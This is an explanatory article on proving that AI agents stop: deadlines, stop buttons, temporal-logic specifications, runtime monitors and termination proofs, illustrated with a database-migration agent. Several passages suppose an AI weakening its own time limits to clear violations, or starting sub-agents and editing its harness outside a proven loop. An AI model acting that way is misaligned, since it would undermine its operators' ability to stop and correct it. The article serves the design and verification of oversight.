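# Guaranteed termination, time limits and verified stop conditions for AI systems

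## What it means for an AI system to be guaranteed to stop

A guarantee that an AI system will stop is an argument, usually a mathematical proof, that every possible run of the system ends in the way its designers require. Programmers have long wanted such arguments for ordinary software, because a program in an endless loop never returns a result and holds up whatever depends on it. More can go wrong with AI systems that act on their own. A language model with access to files, accounts and other programs can keep spending money and changing records for as long as it runs, and the person responsible may have only a rough idea of what it is doing.

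"Guaranteed to stop" can mean that an AI system will eventually finish, that it will finish by a deadline, that it will halt when someone presses a button, or that a person will regain control. Engineers prove these guarantees using different methods and assumptions, and a proof of one guarantee rarely establishes another.

### An agent that moves records

Suppose a company gives an AI agent the job of moving its customer records, in 100 batches, from an old database to a new one. The agent consists of a language model and a harness, which is ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly, runs its tools and decides whether to continue. The agent acts through tool calls, such as requests to copy or check a batch, and each call takes at most 30 seconds. It may also start other agents, called sub-agents, to do part of the job. An operator has a stop button.

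The job as described may never end, because the 30-second limit applies to each call and not to the number of calls. Suppose batch 41 fails because two customers share the same number. The agent may try again, get the same error, try a repair that does not work, and continue like this forever without any call exceeding 30 seconds. It may also copy all 100 batches correctly and then keep checking them. A sub-agent may start sub-agents of its own.

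### The loop around the network

An agent may run for ever, but each pass through its neural network ends, because the usual kind of network performs a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and simple functions. A standard layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs performs a million multiplications whether the question is easy or hard, and the number of layers is the same for every input. In a language model the count also depends on the length of the input text, but that length has a maximum, so the count does too. A few designs repeat some of their layers a variable number of times, and there the designer has to add a limit. To convert the count into seconds, one must also make an assumption about the machine, since a busy processor or a slow connection can delay even a fixed amount of work.

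One pass of a language model produces only one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. To get a whole answer, software adds each new token to the text and runs the model again until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The harness runs a second loop around this one, in which it passes the model's answer to a tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Each sub-agent adds another pair of loops.

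Each pass through the network takes a fixed amount of computation, but this doesn't limit the number of passes, because the network's output helps determine whether there will be another. A model can output another tool call every time, so the loop itself needs a bound. No general method can determine for every program whether it halts (this is the halting problem), but the harness is ordinary code, and an engineer can write its loop so that it is easy to prove that it ends.

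### States, traces, proofs and assumptions

In proofs about running systems, a state is a snapshot of everything that matters at one moment, such as which batches have arrived, which tool call is in progress, which sub-agents are running, and whether the operator has pressed the button. A trace is the sequence of states that one run produces, with times included where they matter. A specification divides all conceivable traces into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A proof shows that every trace the system can produce is acceptable.

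Testing provides less assurance than a guarantee. If a hundred trial migrations end on time, that shows only that those runs were acceptable. The next run may contain a duplicate customer number that keeps it from ending on time.

Every proof also rests on assumptions about the system and its surroundings, such as the 30-second limit on tool calls. If the old database hangs for ten minutes one night, the proof is still valid, but it doesn't apply to that night's run. Anyone relying on the proof therefore needs a separate reason to believe the assumption holds. Sometimes an engineer can make it true, for instance with software that abandons any call after 30 seconds, although the database may keep working on the abandoned request.

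### Four requirements

Eventual termination is a weak requirement. It holds if, in every run, the agent and all its sub-agents eventually halt. This rules out an agent that retries batch 41 forever, but a migration that ends after nine years satisfies it. Observation can't show a violation, because an agent that is still running today may halt tomorrow. The requirement also doesn't guarantee that the work is complete, since an agent that gives up after three batches has halted too.

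A company can plan around a deadline. For the migration, the requirement might be that everything has halted by six o'clock this evening. A system that meets this deadline also stops eventually, and any violation is visible at six. A system that stops eventually can still miss a deadline, either because it is slow or because its running time has no upper bound. For example, if the agent repeats an unreliable call until it succeeds, and each attempt has the same nonzero chance of success, independently of the others, the repetition ends with probability 1, but no fixed number of attempts is enough for every run. Guaranteeing a deadline also requires more assumptions, about how long each tool call takes and how quickly the model answers.

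Stopping on an external signal is a conditional requirement. If the operator presses the button, everything must halt within, say, 60 seconds. An agent can therefore run forever and still comply if nobody presses it. A deadline doesn't meet this requirement, because an agent that is certain to halt by six may keep running after a press at noon. The engineering problem also differs, because the signal can arrive at any moment, even when half a batch is in the new database, and it has to reach sub-agents that the operator may not know about.

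A specification that includes handing control back must also cover the person who receives it. The company might require that, within a few minutes of a stop, the operator can work in both databases and has an accurate record of which batches have moved. An agent can halt promptly and still fail this requirement, for example by leaving a table locked or a batch in both places. A system can also hand over control without halting, as a self-driving car does when it returns the wheel to the driver at speed. Proving that the handover will work requires assuming that the driver is awake or the operator is at the desk, which analysis of the software alone cannot establish.

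### Stopping in guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs of this kind for AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. Given a state and an action, it returns the probabilities of what comes next, or a set of possible probabilities if the designers cannot tell which are right. A *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. It assigns a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1 to each combination of a policy π, the system's rule for choosing actions, and a world model m. A *verifier* computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in an acceptable range. The guarantee may be a proof that the specification holds for all inputs, an upper limit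 on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges as the verifier gets more computing time. For the migration, the world model would cover how the two databases respond and how long they take, the specification could be the six o'clock deadline, and the verifier would check the proof. The paper also allows a verifier that never halts and keeps improving its estimate.

The best-known attempt to build such systems is Safeguarded AI, which David "davidad" Dalrymple launched at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. In 2026 the programme has £59m in funding and concentrates on tools for formal verification and their use in cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Its original aim was to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". Its present director, Ammann, said in *Safeguarded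 AI* in May 2026 that timely international consensus on this had become less likely. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

Stopping appeals to people who work on such guarantees because they can specify it without first defining human values. Dalrymple and colleagues contrast easy specifications with the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable stand-in for harm may work well enough in normal use but stop matching actual harm once a capable system optimises for it. Checking that everything has halted by six o'clock requires a clock and a complete list of running processes. Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of specifications runs from Level 0 (none at all) to Level 7 (everything people might want, in every context). A deadline written by hand would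 fit Level 3, which covers limited properties that are relatively tractable to express formally.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, responded to the objection that provable safety is premature while nobody can formalise "Don't harm humans". They argued that things that are easy to specify can still bring large gains, with computer security as their main example. Their proposed applications include "mortal AI", which is code with an expiry date after which it cannot run on hardware with a trustworthy clock, and a kill switch based on permissions that lapse unless somebody renews them.

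Before the 2024 paper, Dalrymple (davidad) argued along similar lines in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an early draft that he now regards as largely outdated. He held that success at the present stage does not require loading much of human values into machines. His "time-bounded optimization thesis" was that designers can put a time limit on the problem a learning agent is trained to solve, so that agents which perform well avoid lock-in, meaning roughly that they do not fix the future in ways people cannot later undo. He was "pretty confident" of this. The limit might be some decades for the top-level policy and very short for policies that carry out single tasks. However, the thesis concerns how far ahead an agent has reason to plan, and an agent may keep running after the period its reward covers. A shutdown timer connects the planning limit to stopping, because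 it is a reward scheme under which the best policy is to shut down by a fixed time.

A stopping requirement is easy to write down partly because it leaves so much out. An agent meets the six o'clock deadline even if it deletes the old database in its first minute and then halts. Halting can also be the wrong thing to do. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that disabling the controller of a self-driving car in use would not be safe, and that such a system needs a trustworthy backup to bring it to a safe state. What counts as a safe state depends on whether the system is a car, a power grid or a database, so defining it brings back some of the difficulty that the simple requirement avoided.

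Perhaps for that reason, stopping plays a smaller part in the 2024 paper than its appeal would suggest. The paper sketches eight applications: translating program code, driving, household robots, medical diagnosis, managing a computing centre, rewriting old software without bugs, screening DNA synthesis and stabilising the climate. None of the eight has a stopping requirement in its specification. The driving example comes closest, with monitors that check whether the world model's assumptions still hold and a backup that takes over when they do not. Stopping does appear in a separate list of tasks that need no complex specification, which includes AI hardware that is provably "time-limited ('mortal')" or has a remote kill switch. The paper also uses "safety" for the most important requirements of any sort, whereas the word has a narrower, technical meaning in formal methods.

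Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest running a deployed system for a finite period, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless it has passed verification again. This makes verification easier because it has to cover a shorter stretch of behaviour.

A formula in the paper shows another benefit of a short run. Suppose that the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and that a policy provably meets its specification over n steps relative to that model. The policy should then meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower limit is about 90 per cent for a run of 100 steps and about 37 per cent for a run of 1,000. The limit approaches zero as n grows, so without a bound on the number of steps the formula gives no guarantee for any specification, though the true probability may be much higher.

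## Stating the requirement in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for describing traces. Its formulas combine statements that are true or false at a given moment, such as "the system is halted", with operators that specify when those statements hold. ◇ means "at some point from now on", and □ means "at every point from now on". Metric temporal logic adds time limits to both, so ◇[0,60] means "at some point in the next 60 seconds". This notation can express the stopping requirements precisely enough for a program to check them. Writing them out also reveals some strange runs that the everyday wording allows.

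### The formulas

Let *halted* mean that the system is halted and *stop* that the operator presses the button at that moment. Eventual termination is then

◇ halted

which reads "at some point, the system is halted". A deadline of T seconds from the start of the run gives

◇[0,T] halted

The stop button needs a □ in front, because the operator may press it at any time:

□(stop → ◇[0,d] halted)

In words: at every moment, if the operator presses stop, the system is halted at some point in the next d seconds. Formulas of this shape, in which one event must follow another within a stated time, express bounded response. None of the three formulas keeps the system halted afterwards, so that takes another one:

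□(halted → □ halted)

One possible requirement is that once the system halts, it stays halted forever. A company that wants to use the system again will find this too strict, and can instead require that it stay halted until an authorised person restarts it.

For handing back control, let *control* mean that the operator can work in both databases and has an accurate record of which batches have moved. One possible requirement is

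□(stop → ◇[0,300] □[0,600] control)

Within five minutes of any press, the operator must begin ten minutes of uninterrupted control. The inner □ rules out a table that unlocks for a second and locks again. The formula does not include *halted*, so it allows a handover without a halt. For the migration, an engineer would replace *control* with *control and halted*.

When chance plays a part, the deadline may become

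P≥0.999(◇[0,T] halted)

meaning that a run has halted within T seconds with probability at least 0.999. This is a claim about the whole collection of possible runs, and a single late run doesn't refute it. It also matters which event the probability belongs to. Lanotte (2026), in *Protected Cores Are Not Enough*, uses a form in which each occurrence of a trigger must lead to the response, within a time window, with at least a given probability. If every press of a button works with probability 0.999, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 presses is about 63 per cent.

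### Testing the formulas on traces

Lanotte defines the bounded operators over a trace, which is a sequence of observations, each with a timestamp and the set of facts that are true at that time. At an observation made at time t, the formula ◇[a,b] φ is true if φ is true at that observation or a later one with a timestamp between t + a and t + b. The formula □[a,b] φ is true if φ is true at every such observation. If the log contains no observation in the window, the □ formula is true and the ◇ formula is false, whatever the system was doing. A useful trace therefore has regular clock ticks, even when the agent is idle.

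Suppose the migration has ten minutes to finish (T = 600) and must halt within a minute of a press (d = 60). Here are four short traces, with times in seconds:

- Trace A: running at 0, halted at 400.
- Trace B: running at 0, stop pressed at 200, halted at 240, running again at 500.
- Trace C: running at 0, stop pressed at 100, halted at 190.
- Trace D: running at 0, halted at 900.

The state stays the same between entries, and after its last entry each trace repeats its last state forever while the clock advances. The formulas evaluate as follows at the start of each trace.

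| Formula | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ◇ halted | true | true | true | true |
| ◇[0,600] halted | true | true | true | false |
| □(stop → ◇[0,60] halted) | true | true | false | true |
| □(halted → □ halted) | true | false | true | true |

In trace B the agent halts 40 seconds after the press, restarts four minutes later and then runs forever. The trace still satisfies the deadline and the stop requirement, because ◇ requires *halted* to be true at only one moment. The last formula is also needed to ensure that the agent stays stopped. It is not enough on its own, because an agent that never halts satisfies it.

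### What "halted" refers to

So far *halted* has not been defined, and any definition can be used in the logic. The easiest is that the harness has exited, because an engineer can then prove the stop requirement by examining one loop in one program. But that proof does not cover a sub-agent that is still copying batch 57, a request that the database is still processing after the harness abandoned it, or a job that the agent scheduled for midnight.

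A more useful definition for the migration requires that the harness and every sub-agent have exited, including sub-agents started by other sub-agents. It also requires that no database is still executing a request from any of them, and that no timer, scheduled job or queued message remains that would start any of them again.

Suppose a scheduled job caused the restart in trace B. Under the narrow definition, the system halts at 240 seconds and only the "once halted" formula fails. Under the broader definition, the system never halts, because the job is still waiting at 240 seconds. The stop requirement therefore fails, and a monitor can report the failure as soon as the clock passes 260 seconds, four minutes before the agent starts running again. The broader definition also makes it easier to show that a halted system stays halted, because little is left that could restart it.

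A requirement that covers sub-agents and scheduled jobs is harder to prove and requires more monitoring. Someone must keep a complete list of them, and if the list omits a sub-agent still running on a rented server, the monitor's report of *halted* will be wrong. Where the harness can't monitor everything, it is better for the requirement to name the parts it covers ("the harness and all processes on these two machines") than to say "system", which readers may assume includes more.

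### Safety, liveness and what a monitor can report

Eventual halting is a liveness property, while halting by a deadline is a safety property. Lamport introduced these two classes of requirement in 1977 in work on concurrent programs. Informally, a safety property prohibits something bad and a liveness property requires something good to happen. Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined both formally in *Defining Liveness*. A requirement is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can make satisfy the requirement. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies the requirement.

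"Eventually halted" is a liveness property, because after any finite beginning the system could still halt at the next step. "Halted within 600 seconds" is a safety property, because once 600 seconds have passed without a halt, nothing that happens later can satisfy the requirement. "Safety" is a technical term here with no moral meaning, so a deadline for launching a missile would be a safety property too.

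Alpern and Schneider also proved that every requirement combines a safety property and a liveness property. For instance, "the migration finishes with all 100 batches in the new database" combines "it never halts with a batch missing" and "it eventually halts". An agent in an endless loop satisfies only the first, and an agent that gives up after three batches satisfies only the second. The division is useful because the two properties need different kinds of proof. A safety proof uses an invariant, a fact that every step preserves, while a liveness proof uses a quantity that falls as the system runs but cannot fall for ever.

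Whether a requirement is a safety or a liveness property determines what someone watching a running system can conclude. *Quantitative safety and liveness* (Henzinger et al., 2023) describes the distinction in terms of what an observer can reject after finitely many observations. That is always enough to detect a violation of a safety property, but never enough to detect a violation of a liveness property. A runtime monitor can therefore report "met", "violated" or "undecided".

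For "eventually halted", the monitor reports "undecided" until the system halts and "met" from then on, so it can never report "violated". For the ten-minute deadline, it reports "undecided" at first and one of the other verdicts once ten minutes have passed. The stop requirement as a whole is never "met", because the operator might press again, but the monitor can settle each press separately within about a minute. When a formula nests one time limit inside another, the waiting times add up. The hand-back formula allows 300 seconds for control to begin and 600 for it to last, so Lanotte's rule gives a horizon of 900 seconds after the press, and nothing after that can change the verdict.

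The monitor needs its own clock for this. If it observes only the agent's messages, and the agent hangs at 590 seconds, the monitor receives no later timestamp and its verdict stays at "undecided".

A monitor only reports, so an enforcement mechanism is needed to make the system meet the deadline. A deadline is easier to monitor than eventual halting but often harder to prove by hand, because the proof must show that the steps end and also account for how long each one takes.

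### Time must advance

A deadline counts as a safety property only if we assume that time eventually passes it. Suppose an agent never halts, but the timestamps in its trace run 590, 595, 597.5 and so on, each halving the time left until 600. This trace violates "halted within 600 seconds", but no finite part of it shows the violation, because every finite part can be continued so that the agent halts in time. In *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, Henzinger (1992) addressed this by defining safety and liveness relative to a condition, such as the progress of time. When traces like this one are excluded, bounded response behaves like a safety property.

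In a mathematical model of a system, the clock can get stuck in a way that real clocks don't, and then a proof about the model may be worthless. *An Old-Fashioned Recipe for Real Time* (Abadi and Lamport, 1992) represents time as an ordinary variable called *now*. To state that an action happens by a certain time, it adds the rule that *now* never advances past that time until the action has happened. Abadi and Lamport explain that this formula only describes what is supposed to happen, not how the program should make it happen, although it may look as if the program meets its deadlines by stopping the clock. The description can still be impossible to carry out.

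Suppose an engineer's model of the migration includes two timing rules. The agent must halt within 60 seconds of a press, and before halting it must undo any half-copied batch, which takes at least 90 seconds. If the press comes mid-batch, the model's clock stops at 60 seconds, because the first rule does not let time go past 60 until the agent halts, and the second does not let the agent halt before 90. A tool that searches this model for a state in which the agent is still running 61 seconds after a press will find none. It will report that the requirement holds, although the actual agent would miss the limit whenever the press came mid-batch.

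A model can also fit infinitely many steps into a finite time. If the first retry of batch 41 takes 30 seconds and each later retry takes half as long as the one before, the agent can retry infinitely many times before 60 seconds have passed. *Revisiting Timed Specification Theory II* (Chilton, Kwiatkowska and Wang, 2013) calls an execution *zeno* if it contains infinitely many actions but has a finite duration. The name comes from Zeno's paradox about a runner who must cover infinitely many ever shorter distances.

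Adding the assumption that time grows without limit does not repair the model. Abadi and Lamport show why with a message queue whose timing rules conflict. The assumption discards the runs in which the clock sticks, and in the queue those are all the runs in which a message arrives. In the migration, it would discard every run with a press in mid-batch, so the stop requirement would hold because the runs that could violate it had been excluded. They instead require that every finite run the model allows has some continuation in which time grows without limit. The faulty migration model fails this test when a press occurs in mid-batch.

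They also give conditions under which a model passes. Roughly, it has finitely many timed actions, no two of them can be the same step, every time limit is positive, and no action's minimum delay exceeds its maximum. Alternatively, if every step has a minimum duration, searching for deadlocks is enough. They consider this approach adequate in most cases but cumbersome, for instance for network algorithms that count only message delays and treat local work as instantaneous.

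### A button that nobody can press

The stop requirement concerns only what follows a button press, so it rightly holds on any run without one. Alpern and Schneider likewise noted that any rule requiring one event to eventually follow another holds on a run in which neither occurs. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. It becomes a problem when the button cannot be pressed because a cable is loose or the control panel has crashed, since the system then satisfies the stop requirement for any value of d.

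Rewording the requirement will not help as long as it is a condition that every trace must meet. A system that meets such a condition still meets it after its button is removed, because the remaining traces are the old traces without presses, which were already acceptable.

The missing condition concerns which runs are possible. From every state that the system can reach while it is running, there must be some run in which the next event is a press. In a branching-time logic, which can refer to alternative futures, this is

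AG(running → EX stop)

AG means "at every point of every run" and EX means "in some run, at the next step", where any passage of time counts as a separate step. This formula and the original together require that the operator can always press the button and that a press always works.

The word *stop* also needs a careful definition. It should mean that the operator has pressed the button, so that the time limit includes the time the signal takes to reach the harness. If it means that the harness has received a stop message, a broken connection makes the formula vacuously true again, because no message ever arrives. A proof of the extra condition is still about a model in which the button works, so someone has to test the real button from time to time.

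### Checking the formulas by machine

Most tools that automatically check timed requirements build on timed automata, which Alur and Dill (1994) proposed in *A theory of timed automata* as a model of real-time systems. A timed automaton is a diagram of states and transitions with a finite number of clocks. All the clocks run at the same speed, a transition can reset some of them to zero, and conditions on the clocks determine when a transition is possible. For the migration, three states may be enough: *running*, *stopping* and *halted*. A press moves the automaton from *running* to *stopping* and resets a clock x to zero. The conditions on the transition from *stopping* to *halted* describe how long the agent may take to halt.

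To check the stop requirement, the engineer writes a second automaton that accepts exactly the bad runs. It waits for a press, starts its own clock and accepts if the clock passes 60 without a halt. A tool then combines the two automata and searches for a run that both allow. Any run it finds is an example of the failure, and if it finds none, the requirement holds for every run of the model. The search always ends because the clocks' infinitely many values fall into finitely many groups, and the values within each group lead to the same behaviour. Alur and Dill's algorithm needs memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the automaton, though it may take a very long time.

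Alur and Dill showed that no algorithm can decide in general whether every run of one timed automaton is also a run of another, so it helps to describe the violations directly. No algorithm can answer some questions about metric temporal logic if time limits can be single instants, such as "after exactly 60 seconds". Those questions become answerable if every time limit is an interval, such as "within 60 seconds", which is usually enough for a stopping requirement.

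Timed automata often include invariants, conditions that must hold while the system is in a given state. An invariant of x ≤ 60 on *stopping* forces the automaton to leave that state within 60 seconds. If it has no possible transition out by then, the model's clock stops, as in the example with the 90-second clean-up. Chilton and colleagues call a specification realisable only if it never relies on stopping the clock, and they give a procedure for removing such behaviour from combined specifications.

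For machines that move, the facts in a formula are usually measurements. Signal temporal logic applies the same bounded operators to continuous quantities, such as speed or temperature. For example, a robot arm might be required to slow to below one centimetre per second within two seconds of a press of the stop button, and to stay below that speed for ten seconds. Ahmad and Jeannin (2021), in *A Program Logic to Verify Signal Temporal Logic Specifications of Hybrid Systems*, give the example of a self-driving car that must brake within a set number of seconds of spotting a stop sign. A rule that it must brake "eventually" would allow it to brake after passing the sign.

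Engineers have used signal temporal logic mainly for monitoring, which checks a formula against one recorded run. Ahmad and Jeannin combined it with a logic for programs that control physical processes, so that a proof can cover all the runs of such a program. In their main example, a skidding car switches on its traction control, and its wheel rotation must fall below a threshold between one and five seconds later. They require each run to be long enough to settle the formula, so a three-second run would be too short for this example.

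### When somebody revises the requirement

A time limit that suits a system today may not suit it next year. If the company moves the old database to a slower server, undoing half a batch may take 80 seconds instead of 40, and the monitor will repeatedly report violations when someone presses stop. The violations alone don't show whether the limit has become unrealistic or the system less safe. An AI system could study the traces and propose a new formula. But if it can rewrite the formula freely, it can remove all the violations by weakening the requirement, for instance by raising the limit from 60 seconds to 6,000.

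Lanotte therefore treats the AI's proposals as untrusted and has a separate program, the governor, decide whether to accept them. Before deployment, the designer fixes a protected trigger, a protected response, and a set of allowed time windows and probabilities. A revision can only add alternatives to the trigger ("the protected trigger or something else") and requirements to the response ("the protected response and something else"). If the protected trigger is the operator's press and the protected response is *halted*, no revision can exclude some presses from the rule or accept a pause in place of a halt.

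The limit itself can still get weaker, because Lanotte's rules let a new version be less strict than the old one as long as it stays within the allowed set. If the designer allows anything from 30 to 120 seconds, a requirement that began at 60 may end at 120. The designer should therefore choose the outer limit as if it were the requirement.

A revision can also take effect before the system has responded to an earlier press. Lanotte attaches each press to the version of the rule in force when it occurred. If the operator presses at noon under the 60-second rule and a 120-second rule takes effect 30 seconds later, the system must still respond by 12:01. If the new rule applied to the old press, a system could avoid a violation by changing the rule before the deadline.

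The governor also requires evidence that the system meets the new formula. It counts only cases that arise after the AI has made its proposal, so that the AI cannot fit the formula to the data that will test it. Lanotte's central result is that a high overall success rate is not enough. Suppose 99 per cent of stop signals come from an automatic budget check and all of them work, while the other one per cent come from the operator and all of them fail. The overall success rate is still 99 per cent. Lanotte proves that two situations can have the same overall rate while the success rate on protected triggers is 0.99 in one and 0 in the other. A governor that looks only at the overall rate will, with probability 1, eventually approve the revision in the bad situation, whereas one that also tests the protected triggers separately never will.

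This failure doesn't require a deceptive AI. In Lanotte's experiments, the proposer was a simple model that ranked candidate formulas by their predicted overall success and was not given the rate on protected triggers. The experiments used synthetic data, so they show how the failure can happen but not how common it would be in practice.

The separate test takes a long time when protected cases are rare. To certify a success rate of at least 0.9 on protected triggers, with an error probability of 0.0125, Lanotte's method needs 928 protected triggers with no failures. If these make up one per cent of all triggers, the governor must wait for about 92,800 triggers. For a success rate of 0.999, the same formula requires roughly 19 million protected cases with no failures. The numbers are this large because the method deliberately avoids assuming that the cases are independent. If they are independent,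 and the engineer fixes their number in advance, about 4,400 are enough to certify the 0.999 rate.

Few operators will press a stop button even 928 times, so nearly all the evidence would have to come from test presses. The certificate also covers only the cases used to produce it, and applying it to later cases assumes that the system keeps behaving the same way. The approach therefore suits frequent events, such as the hospital alarms Lanotte mentions, better than emergency stops, where the limit rarely changes and a person can decide each change.

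## Proving that a program always finishes

Monitoring cannot replace a proof that a program eventually halts, because eventual halting is a liveness property. Programmers have known since the 1940s how to prove that ordinary loops halt, but no single method works for every program.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually halts on that input. The proof that no program can do this goes back to the diagonal argument in Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). The usual modern version supposes that there is a checker that always finishes and always answers correctly. Another program, D, can then take the text of any program and use the checker to find out whether that program halts when given its own text. D loops forever if the answer is yes and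 halts if the answer is no. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the checker answers. The checker is wrong about D, so no such checker can exist.

This rules out a single procedure that always finishes and is right about every program. A checker that sometimes returns "don't know" is still possible, and so is a proof about one particular program. A company can also decide to run only programs written in a form that is easy to check.

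A deadline removes the difficulty when the input is known. A checker can find out whether a program halts within a million steps by running it for that long. D cannot make this checker wrong, because it has to wait for the checker's answer before doing anything else. That wait uses up its million steps, so "does not halt in time" is the correct answer.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the negative result to almost any question about what a program computes. Fox (2024) states it exactly in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. A program's function is the output, if any, that it gives for each input, and a property is a set of functions. A property is nontrivial if some computable functions have it and others don't. The theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's function has a given nontrivial property. So no algorithm can determine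 whether an arbitrary program ever outputs the command to delete a database.

As Fox stresses, the theorem is about deciding the question for every program, and it leaves open whether the question can be decided for a particular one. It also doesn't cover facts about how a program works. For example, some programs have five states and others don't, and anyone can check this by counting. The theorem doesn't cover the number of tool calls a program makes either, because two programs can give the same outputs after different numbers of calls. Questions of this sort may still be undecidable for other reasons.

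A recent result shows how much can be proved despite the halting problem. A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer that follows a fixed table of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) settled whether each machine with five states and two symbols halts when it starts on a blank tape. They reduced about 16.7 trillion machines to 181,385,789 cases, wrote programs that each handle a large family of machines, and proved the last 13 cases individually. One of those 13 runs chaotically for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into an endless loop, so nobody could have found the answer by running it. The longest run that halts takes 47,176,870 steps. Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the whole argument.

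Slightly larger machines can be much harder to analyse. Blanchard and colleagues report that whether certain six-state machines halt is an open question, which they believe is mathematically hard. Another machine, with 25 states, searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and halts if it finds one. Proving that this machine never halts would prove Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742. A short program can therefore be very hard to analyse, but a program that moves customer records does not need to include a problem of this kind.

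### Ranking functions

The standard way to prove that a loop ends is to find a ranking function, a quantity that falls on every pass and cannot fall forever. The simplest example is a whole number that never goes below zero. If it starts at 100 and each pass lowers it by at least one, the loop can make at most 100 passes.

Turing used this method in *Checking a large routine*, a three-page paper he presented on 24 June 1949 at the inaugural conference of the EDSAC computer in Cambridge, according to the Turing Archive's *AMT/B/8*. His example was a program that calculates factorials by repeated addition, with one loop inside another. Wiedijk's *A large routine* explains that Turing used invariants to show that the result is correct and a decreasing quantity to show that the program ends. Robert Floyd generalized the method in 1967 to allow quantities from any ordered set that has no endless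 descending sequence.

For the migration, suppose the engineer allows each batch three retries and writes the harness's loop like this:

```
batches_left = 100
retries_left = 3
while batches_left > 0:
    ok = copy_next_batch()            # one tool call
    if ok or retries_left == 0:
        batches_left = batches_left - 1   # copied, or logged as failed
        retries_left = 3
    else:
        retries_left = retries_left - 1
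```

The number of batches left is not a ranking function, because it stays the same during a retry. The number of retries left isn't one either, because it returns to 3 after every batch. The sum of the two also isn't one, because it can increase. When batch 41 fails for the last time, the sum is 60 (60 batches and no retries), and on the next pass it is 62 (59 batches and 3 retries).

The pair (batches left, retries left) does work if pairs are compared lexicographically, which is the order used for words in a dictionary. The first numbers decide the order, and the second numbers matter only when the first are equal. While batch 41 keeps failing, the pair goes from (60, 3) to (60, 2), (60, 1), (60, 0) and then (59, 3). Each step lowers the pair in this order, and no sequence of pairs of non-negative whole numbers can keep decreasing forever, so the loop must end.

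Each batch needs at most four calls, the first attempt and three retries, so the loop makes at most 400 calls. The same bound follows from the quantity 4b + r − 3, where b is the number of batches left and r is the number of retries left for the current batch. This quantity starts at 400, falls by at least one with every call and is zero when no batches are left.

The proof assumes nothing about the language model. Even if the model misreads every error message or proposes a useless repair each time, the loop makes at most 400 calls. But the proof requires that each pass makes only one call and that nothing except these lines changes the two counters. If the model can edit the harness's memory, start sub-agents outside the loop or send the agent back to repair batches it has already finished, the engineer needs a new proof. A loop whose exit depends on chance may also need a different kind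 of argument, because there may be no quantity that falls on every pass.

### From counts to seconds

If each of the 400 calls takes at most 30 seconds, the calls take at most 12,000 seconds, or 3 hours and 20 minutes. A migration that must end by 6:00 p.m. would have to start by 2:40 p.m. This excludes the time the model needs to produce its answers. If it needs up to 10 seconds before each call, the limit rises to about 4 hours and 27 minutes, and the latest start is about 1:33 p.m.

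A proof that a program terminates does not show that it will finish in a practical amount of time. Suppose the engineer makes a seemingly small improvement so that, after a batch's fourth failure, the harness splits it in two and tries each half, logging a failure only when a single-record batch has failed four times. The number of batches left can now rise, but a different ranking function still proves termination. It has three parts, again in lexicographic order: the records left, the records left minus the batches left, and the retries left. Finishing a batch lowers the first, splitting a batch lowers the second without changing the first, and a retry lowers only the third. However, if each batch starts with 1,000 records, the worst case is 799,600 calls, which would take about nine months at 30 seconds each.

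There may also be no upper bound on the number of calls. If the model can set the number of retries for each new batch to any whole number, the pair (batches left, retries left) still decreases on every pass, so every run ends. But no number of calls fixed in advance is enough for every run.

Worst-case execution time analysis calculates an upper limit on how long a program can take to run. Engineers use it for programs such as brake controllers, where a late answer may be as bad as a wrong one. They first establish how many times each loop can repeat, then work out how long each stretch of code can take on the particular processor, and finally look for the slowest path through the program. The second step is often the hardest, because the same instruction may take a few processor cycles if its data is in the cache and hundreds if the data must come from main memory. Timing many test runs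 can easily miss the slowest case. A sound analysis avoids this by using the worst case wherever the timing is uncertain, so its result is often well above any time that occurs in practice.

Such an analysis is not feasible for a database on somebody else's server, because the load from other customers affects how long each answer takes. The 30-second limit therefore still depends on the software that abandons slow calls.

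### Provers that search for the argument

The engineer found the pair (batches left, retries left) by thinking about the loop. Automated termination provers search for such arguments. They can look for a ranking function of a fixed form, such as a weighted sum of the program's variables, but a large program may need a complicated function that covers many loops at once.

Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko introduced an alternative in 2004 that lets a tool build the argument from simple pieces. A *transition invariant* is a statement that holds between any state in a run and any later state in that run. For the migration loop, one such statement is "either fewer batches are left, or the same number of batches and fewer retries are left". Each half describes a change that cannot repeat forever. Podelski and Rybalchenko proved that a program always terminates if it has a transition invariant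 made of finitely many pieces of this sort. The tool doesn't have to combine the pieces into one ranking function.

The statement must hold between all pairs of earlier and later states, because comparing only neighbouring states is not enough. Suppose a program has two counters and alternates between moving one unit from the first to the second and moving it back. At every step one counter or the other falls, yet the program runs forever. Comparing states two steps apart reveals the problem, because both counters are back where they started.

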